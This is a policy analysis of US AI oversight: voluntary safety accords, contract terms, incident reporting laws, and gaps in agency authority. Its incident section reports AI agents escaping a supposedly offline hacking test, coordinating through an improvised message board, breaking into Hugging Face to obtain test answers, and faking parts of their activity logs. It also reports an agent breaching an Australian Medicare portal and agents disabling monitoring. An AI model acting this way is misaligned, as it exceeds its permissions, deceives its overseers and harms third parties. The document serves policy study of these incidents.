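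The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception if it was likely to mislead customers. The agency has enforced voluntary programs this way before. In 2014 it settled with 12 companies that had falsely claimed to be current participants in the US-EU Safe Harbor framework, a voluntary set of privacy principles.

The FTC's case would depend more on what the company told its customers than on whether it had signed the commitment. If a developer claimed on its website on January 2 that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but had not hired one, the FTC would have a good case, especially if the developer used the claim to sell its products to hospitals or banks. The case would be much weaker if the developer had openly announced that it needed until March to hire an auditor. The FTC would also have difficulty objecting to a lenient audit if the developer had promised only to have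 one.

Politics might also discourage the FTC from acting against companies that the president wants to police themselves. But the FTC confirmed its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic the day after the signing, so the accord has not protected them from scrutiny.

State law may provide a firmer basis for enforcing the accord's commitments. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer included the accord's outside audits in its framework, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise without showing that the developer had misled customers.

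### What changed since 2023

The Biden White House obtained similar promises in July 2023. Seven companies signed first, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and nine more joined later, including Nvidia. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also agreed to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits, and to help people recognize AI-generated content.

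The 2023 commitments were broader and more public than the 2026 accord, but they included no outside auditor to check compliance. The accord adds outside auditors and makes a board committee responsible for the results. Its weakness is that the auditors report to the board, and the accord is not known to require companies to publish the auditors' findings. Combining the 2023 public reports with the 2026 audits would be better than either alone.

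The government had no way to enforce either set of promises. President Biden followed the first in October 2023 with an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The White House is now considering giving the 2026 accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does so by executive order, a president could revoke that order just as quickly.

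### Contracts and promises compared

| | Contract terms | Supply-chain designation | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal suppliers and, through them, many subcontractors | Defense offices and contractors, which must stop using the product in defense work | Six signatories, with no legal duty |
| Who can see the terms | Anyone, for standard clauses; often only the parties, for negotiated terms | The company; the public learned the reasons through lawsuits | Anyone, for the two-page accord; the board, for the audit reports |
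| Who can appeal | Bidders and contractors; subcontractors usually cannot | The designated company, in court | Nobody, because there is no order to appeal |
| Effect on a company that does not sell to the government | None, unless its customers do | Possible loss of customers that do defense work | None, unless it signed |

Contracts are a stronger tool than voluntary commitments because the government can stop paying or sue. They are also harder to challenge than public regulations. A bidder can protest an unfair condition, but Tillipman points out that the protest might never reach a classified benchmark behind the condition. When a customer passes a federal requirement on to a developer, the developer usually has no contract with the government to sue over. The public learned the details of Anthropic's negotiations largely because the company went to court.

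A company can in principle avoid contract terms by giving up federal work, but Anthropic's experience shows how expensive that can be. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider boycott together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million agreement with the department. This is the company's own estimate and includes the effect of the boycott, which Lin ruled unlawful, but more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

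Neither tool would constrain a developer that sells only to consumers and has not signed the accord. It could train a model as capable as OpenAI's without an outside auditor, and federal purchasing officers would have no influence over it. Nor would either tool constrain a signatory's internal use of a new model if no contract covers that use and the company ignores the accord. The six companies acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, which would be the only way to bind developers that neither sell to the government nor volunteer.

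## Responding when an AI system causes a security incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review before release would not have caught the problem. Several federal bodies had some reason to respond, but none was responsible for finding out why the break-in happened.

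### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in an environment meant to have no internet access, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They coordinated through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

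The attack involved more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

Most of the dates in this table up to July 21 come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

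| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet during training, and an internal team notices some of this activity around the same time | OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test; they advise that it can continue | OpenAI |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and take it offline | OpenAI |
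| July 6–7 | OpenAI tells the software's maker about the flaw, then resumes hacking tests | OpenAI, JFrog |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face, law enforcement |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone |
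| August 10 | A state official tells a hearing that California's AI law did not require a report | California |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | Alabama |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, publish theirs | OpenAI, METR, Redwood |
| By September | Members of Congress demand records, with little success | Congress |
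| September 30 | California serves a subpoena, and the FTC confirms its investigation | California, FTC |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | California |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realize that its agents were responsible, and it began its search only after a new alert on July 19. The company concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The report's list of key events gives no date for contact with any federal agency. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the article does not name them.

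### Which federal bodies had a role

A 2016 presidential directive divided the federal response to serious cyber incidents. The FBI and the Justice Department pursue whoever is responsible, while the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, helps victims secure their systems. The FBI could investigate the break-in because it may have been a crime, but it can examine whether OpenAI tests its models safely only if that helps to prove a crime.

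CISA had a reason to get involved because the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in software that many other organizations use. It could warn those organizations and offer help to Hugging Face, but it could not make OpenAI hand over records or change its tests.

The incident was also closely related to CAISI's work on hacking and on agents that cheat on evaluations. But CAISI's agreement with OpenAI may not cover a prototype that the company does not plan to release. That prototype did most of the hacking, and no release review covered it. GPT-5.6, which officials had just delayed, played a smaller part in the attack.

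The FTC's consumer protection investigation is meant to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, not how to prevent another break-in. Congress can investigate almost anything it could legislate on, but a letter from individual members has no legal force, so a committee would have to subpoena OpenAI to compel an answer.

### The problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal computer crime law, applies to anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. One of its offenses covers unintended damage, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but software cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors would probably need to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access, and could then try to hold the company responsible for that employee's act.

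Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. This gives OpenAI only limited help under the Act, which does not generally require malice. For example, a student who deliberately enters a bank's network out of curiosity can violate it. OpenAI's better defense is that nobody there wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

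Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning what its agents were doing, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. The published evidence fits carelessness better, because staff investigated the June alert and the leaders responsible for handling incidents reportedly did not understand what the message board meant. Prosecutors would have a much stronger argument if OpenAI repeated the test under the same conditions and its agents attacked another company.

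KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose. The damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, but Chaudhry said the act would likely be a crime and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

Hugging Face could sue under the Act for its losses, but it would also have to prove intent, and the Act bars claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence suit would avoid both problems.

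### Who had to report the incident

As of September 4, 2026, the federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was still pending, more than two years after CISA proposed it (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covered companies will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Nextgov reported in July that CISA aimed to finalize the rule by September (*CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026).

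Even a finished rule might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. CIRCIA puts the duty on the organization whose systems an intruder compromises, and Inside Privacy notes that it covers only entities in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Hugging Face might have been covered as an information technology company. OpenAI might have had to report the damage to its own servers, but not its agents' attack on someone else. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena it and refer it to the Justice Department, but CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report.

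California's SB 53 puts the duty on the developer instead. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers that fail to report face the same penalties as those that break their safety frameworks, up to $1 million per violation, as O’Melveny, a law firm, explains. The law covers four kinds of incident:

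- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The California State Assembly summarized the threshold for such risks as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

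Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three kinds, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth is more debatable. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not deception. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California would still have to show that this deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

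New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's list of reportable incidents closely follows California's, so it might not have required a report either.

The next table shows when each report would have been due if its reporting rule had applied. It uses two possible dates of discovery: July 5, when OpenAI found that agents controlled its server, and July 20, when it discovered the agents' link to Hugging Face.

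| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Due if discovered July 5 | Due if discovered July 20 | In force in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | Developer to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | July 6 | July 21 | Yes |
| CIRCIA | Victim to CISA | 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 | No |
| RAISE Act | Developer to New York State | 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 | No |
| SB 53, other incidents | Developer to California's emergency office | 15 days | July 20 | August 4 | Yes |

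If the deadlines ran from July 20, OpenAI's public announcement came early enough to meet all four. If they ran from July 5, a 72-hour report would have arrived three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and a 15-day report would have arrived a week after the agents stopped. The 72-hour deadline would have helped only if the law covered an escape that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company. Officials would also have needed someone who could recognize the danger and a way to get OpenAI to pause its tests.

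OpenAI has since called for California to strengthen SB 53, according to Mission Local. The most useful change would be to require reports of near misses, such as an agent gaining internet access that its developer had tried to block.

### The Medicare breach

A company that decides for itself when and how to notify a victim can take weeks to do so, as an earlier incident in Australia shows. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents released by the Australian government to build a timeline of the incident. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, and it emailed the agency on September 10.

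This was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have expired by August 15, and a 15-day one by August 27. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, during a review of billions of past agent runs. Such a deadline would not shorten that delay, and may even discourage a company from looking for breaches. The rules would also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

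OpenAI emailed its notice to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI held a technical briefing on September 22.

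The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. If it had reached patient records, the three-month delay could have been much more harmful. None of the American laws in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since the reports go to American officials. A useful rule would require the developer to notify the victim directly and give each government a contact point monitored around the clock.

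Australia is examining whether it could charge OpenAI with a crime. Its law on unauthorized access also requires intent, but prosecutors can prove a company's intent partly by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offense. That may make a case easier to bring than in the United States, although prosecutors would still have to connect the culture to this kind of break-in.

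### California sues

State attorneys general began acting on the Hugging Face attack in August. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama sent a subpoena the same month. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, apparently the first state to do so, according to a BBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June over other risks to consumers.

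California is relying on two general laws instead of SB 53. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents were escaping and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

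*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which gives that reply some support, but it does not address the claims that OpenAI ignored specific warnings or made misleading promises.

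The deception claim is more conventional than the public nuisance claim. To support the nuisance claim, California can cite a 2017 appeals court decision that held former makers of lead paint responsible for promoting it for use in homes even though they knew it was dangerous. OpenAI can respond that its agents harmed a few identifiable companies and did not interfere with a right of the general public. California answers that the next escape could affect critical infrastructure, but accepting that argument would require the court to act more on risk than on past harm.

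California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. More importantly, the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. If California wins, a state judge in San Francisco could set testing conditions that no federal agency has set, though only for OpenAI.

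### An accident investigator for AI

In civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules and can fine an airline or ground a plane, which the NTSB cannot do. Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and of some incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. They must also preserve the wreckage and records, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas. If a crash appears to be a deliberate crime, the FBI can take the lead in the investigation.

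METR and Redwood provided the nearest equivalent for the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused mostly on July 7 to 13, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026). At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. So they could study why the agents attacked, but not why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

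The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. But if the company sets the terms of the investigation, it can exclude the questions most likely to embarrass it.

The federal government has already tried a version of the National Transportation Safety Board for computer security. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and two years later the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. The board had no subpoena power, however, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025.

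An investigator of AI incidents would need a law that makes companies report escapes and near misses, preserve evidence and answer questions. The evidence would include the model's weights as well as its logs and training records, because investigators might have to run the model again to understand its behavior. OpenAI encrypted its prototype and restricted access to it, but no AI incident law required the company to keep it.

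The investigator should also be separate from the offices that promote or test AI. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s to make it independent. If CAISI investigated a model it had tested before the accident, it would have to judge its own work.

The NTSB's relationship with the FAA would be harder to reproduce. The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, but the Transportation Department must respond to them, and the FAA can turn them into binding rules. No federal agency has the FAA's role for AI testing. An AI investigator could recommend better isolation for hacking tests, but companies could ignore the advice unless Congress gave a regulator the power to act on it.

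### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Companies can object that investigators would expose valuable secrets about how they train models. xAI argued something similar in December 2025 when it sued California over a law on disclosing training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That law requires public disclosure, whereas an investigator could examine the data in private and publish only the lessons that other developers need. SB 53 already limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know (text published by Counsel Stack). Leaks would remain a risk, and details of one escape could help someone cause another. The investigator should therefore keep few copies of the data and delay publishing any flaw that others have not fixed.

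Companies also have reason to worry that anything they admit will be used in a lawsuit. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own report about agents that disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI.

Aviation law deals with this by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages while letting victims use the underlying facts. CIRCIA similarly keeps a company's incident report out of court but does not protect records the company would have had anyway. An AI law could do the same. OpenAI's explanation to the investigator would be protected, but Hugging Face or California could still obtain the original logs and staff messages. The protection should apply only to companies that report on time. Under a 72-hour rule that covered both incidents,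 OpenAI could have qualified for protection for the Hugging Face attack if the 72 hours began on July 20, but not for the Medicare breach.

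## Finding the capabilities and activities that no agency covers

No federal review covered the prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Officials could look for other matters over which no agency has authority before an accident reveals them. They would do better to start from what models can do than from a list of agencies and their duties, which includes only what somebody has already thought to assign.

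### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the capability or activity, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Choose a point at which someone could still intervene: training, internal use (a company's use of a model in its own work), release, or misuse after release.
3. Identify the agency with the expertise to recognize the danger at that point.
4. Identify the agency with the legal power to order a change at that point.
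5. Check whether they are the same agency.

If one agency has the expertise and another has the power to act, the first needs to be required to warn the second by a set deadline. If no agency has the power to act, closing the gap usually takes a new law.

The second step matters because the answer can change from one point to the next. For example, it is a federal crime to use a model to break into a bank, but not to train a model capable of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments need to be able to intervene during development, at release and afterward, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly.

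The table applies the procedure at the earliest point where intervention would be useful.

| Capability or activity | Point of intervention | Most expertise | Legal power at that point | Same agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Before release | NSA, CAISI | BIS, for access by foreigners (disputed) | No |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Before release | CAISI, health agencies, Energy Department laboratories | None over a domestic release | No |
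| Nuclear weapons information | Training and release | Energy Department | Energy Department, with the Justice Department in court | Largely |
| Loss of control over agents | Internal use | Developers, CAISI | None before someone is harmed | No |
| Automated AI research | Internal use | Developers | None | No |
| Open-weight release | Before publication | CAISI, NSA | None over a domestic release | No |

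### Where the experts lack the power

Several agencies work on cyberattacks, but none has both the expertise and clear authority over releases. In early September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI chose this restriction itself. If the NSA had considered it too weak, BIS would have had to issue any order, on the doubtful theory that foreigners' access to a model is an export. Such disagreements may become more frequent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an August letter whose signatories expected AI models to carry out more frequent and complicated attacks in the following months.

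The law on biological weapons applies mostly to people and materials. Making such a weapon is a crime, and laboratories must register with the government before they hold certain dangerous pathogens. A 1999 law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. If CAISI found that a model could guide a beginner through most of the work of making a dangerous toxin, it could only warn the developer. The developer would have no such intent, and the beginner would have no laboratory for officials to inspect.

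Nuclear information is the best covered. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produced it, so the law can cover a secret that a private company's model generates on its own. The Energy Department employs people who can recognize such a secret, and the Justice Department can ask a court to stop its disclosure. In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Applying the Act to a model's answers would raise new legal questions, but officials would at least have a statute to start from.

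Automated AI research means using models to design, train and test new models. OpenAI has tracked this ability under its safety framework since 2025, alongside hacking and the development of biological and chemical weapons. The danger is indirect, since faster research could produce models with abilities that nobody has learned to test or contain. No federal agency has the job of measuring how much of a company's research is done by its models.

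### Models that only their developers use

A company that uses a model only internally has no reason to ask for a review under Executive Order 14409. In the earlier example of a model finished on January 4, 2027, and released on March 17, the developer's staff could have used the model for 72 days before the public did. CAISI would have seen it after a week, but only because the developer volunteered. If the developer had never released the model, its staff could have used it indefinitely without any federal deadline.

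Internal use can hurt outsiders when agents escape, as Hugging Face found, or when someone steals a model or its results. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". A spy who copied the researchers' notes could have used those weaknesses before any customer had access to the models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal this work. On December 8 the NSA warned that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

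Even so, the companies largely decide for themselves how well to protect unreleased models. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of security for model weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company then met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a foreign state. Anthropic and OpenAI report that they have since tightened security around their most capable models.

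California has the most direct rule on internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model that staff began using on January 4 might therefore not appear in a summary until April. The office also cannot order the company to stop using the model.

A federal rule could require the report much earlier, for example within 72 hours after a company first gives a powerful model access to the internet, its own code or the training of another model. Tying the report to access would work better than requiring one for every new version, because developers produce many versions during training and most never do anything important. The report would still need to go to an office that could order better isolation.

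### Training runs and the 2023 reporting rule

For 15 months the federal government had a way to learn about powerful models before their release. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information about industries important to national defense. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests, and companies with large computing clusters had to report those. These duties applied whether or not a model was released, so they would have covered a model like OpenAI's prototype if its training passed the threshold.

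A developer can estimate its total in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer would not have had to report it. With 40 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have had to report it. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

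Belfield accepts that regulating a model's abilities would be more direct than counting operations, but officials often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone could already steal it. The threshold also affected only a few rich companies, and Belfield expected it to rise over time.

The cryptography discoveries point to a weakness of any such threshold. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. A threshold based on training does not count the computing power a company later uses to run the finished model on a hard problem. Two companies with identical models could pose very different risks if one ran its model a thousand times longer.

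In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no compulsory federal reporting replaced it. The government relied instead on CAISI's voluntary agreements and, from June 2026, on the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. California's SB 53 defines the developers it covers by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but does not require them to announce a training run in advance.

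A president could quickly restore reporting by order under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. But this would only give the government information. Belfield proposed going further in stages, from advance notice to risk assessments and eventually to approval of particular training runs. A developer that refused to take part would no longer be able to accumulate advanced chips. This proposal would give the government control over domestic training, which the 2023 order did not attempt, and would almost certainly need a new statute.

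### After a developer publishes the weights

The August framework exempts open-weight models, and an agency that discovers a danger after publication can do little about the model. It can ask Hugging Face to take down the files, but other sites may have copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with further training. Export controls help little because BIS generally does not regulate freely available software. BIS made an exception for some 3-D printed gun files in 2020 and could try to write a similar one for weights. It would have to apply the exception before publication, and Vagle is uncertain whether weights are speech, so a developer would have a serious First Amendment argument.

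The government has more options with foreign models, although they mostly affect legitimate users and wouldn't stop a criminal who already has the files. In 2024 Commerce banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software because of the company's ties to Russia, and it could likewise try to ban American cloud services from offering a Chinese model. Agencies can also keep the model off their own computers.

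Officials can still make the model less useful to attackers. CISA can tell organizations which software to patch first, and prosecutors can charge people who misuse the model. Running the largest open models takes several expensive chips, so many users rent the chips. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for cloud companies to verify their customers. Verification could catch some large operations, but not someone who owns the necessary chips or rents them abroad.

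These defenses take time, and the time available depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in hacking. If a closed model with a dangerous new ability came out on March 17, 2027, an open model might match it by mid-June on the first estimate, or between mid-September and mid-October on the second. A hospital that replaces its software once a year would not be ready in either case.

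Testing closed models before release is therefore also useful for open ones, because it shows officials early what anyone may soon be able to download. To make full use of that lead time, officials would have to share what they learn with the people who write and maintain vulnerable software.

### The cryptography request

The events of December 2026 show what can happen when a new capability appears before any rule covers it. There had been public warning signs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

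Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress, according to VandeHei, who relied on unnamed sources. The public learned more on December 2 from a joint statement in which the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

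News outlets then reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. The two companies wrote that they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to commercial and internal models. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Most of these accounts would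 be compatible if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but continued other work, which they may have done.

*NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (Democracy Now!, 2026) found it unclear what legal authority the NSA had to impose restrictions. None of the most likely sources of authority would clearly have supported an order to pause private research.

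| Possible authority | Who holds it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, with other agencies | Support a voluntary review of a model, but no limit on research |
| Classification rules | Officials whom the president authorizes | Protect information that the government owns, produces or controls |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Patent Office, at an agency's request | Keep an invention secret once someone applies for a patent |
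| Export controls | BIS | Restrict sharing unpublished methods with foreign staff |
| Contract terms | Defense Department and other buyers | Limit work that a contract covers |

After the June order against Anthropic, the most credible threat was probably export control, which Commerce administers. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, since nobody wants to be responsible for a tool that breaks the internet's security. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds. The request therefore seems to have relied on the companies' agreement, backed by the implied threat of other agencies' powers. This has a precedent from 1981, when a group of academics and NSA officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing them.

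According to Geo News, the NSA was also considering formal limits. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users might lose some abilities, and the NSA might see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these limits would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

Neither the NSA nor NIST has a clear power to stop a company from doing AI encryption research. The NSA has the most expertise, but it also breaks codes. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013. NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards, but Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's one statement named no algorithms and that the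 NSA had been the most useful source of technical information.

The informal arrangement had some benefits. The companies reported what they found, the government warned the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. But one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead if Chinese researchers were working on the same problems, although the pause affected only one field of research.

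Other researchers have lost access too. Grubbs, a cryptographer, reported that Anthropic now prohibits customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that they might block some legitimate mathematics. That low share is not very reassuring, because few people do this research and NIST depends on them to attack proposed standards in public. HAWK was a candidate for such a standard. A university researcher who wanted to repeat Anthropic's July work with Claude might now be unable to, and would have no agency decision to appeal.

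### What existing law already covers

Some people would leave most of these problems to general laws and industry regulators, a position close to Ferguson's at the FTC. An AI system that diagnoses cancer may need the Food and Drug Administration's approval, and the highway safety agency can order a recall of cars with dangerous driving software. These agencies know their industries better than a general AI regulator would. A rule about one use also doesn't restrict the many people who use the same model for something harmless.

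This argument is strongest for nuclear information, where the Atomic Energy Act covers the information itself. It also applies to deliberate misuse in the cyberattack and weapons rows, since hacking and making biological or chemical weapons are already crimes. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who want new rules for frontier models, think existing law should cover people who intentionally build narrow AI systems for dangerous purposes. They mention a drug-discovery system that found more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Congress could amend the weapons laws if they do not clearly cover such a project.

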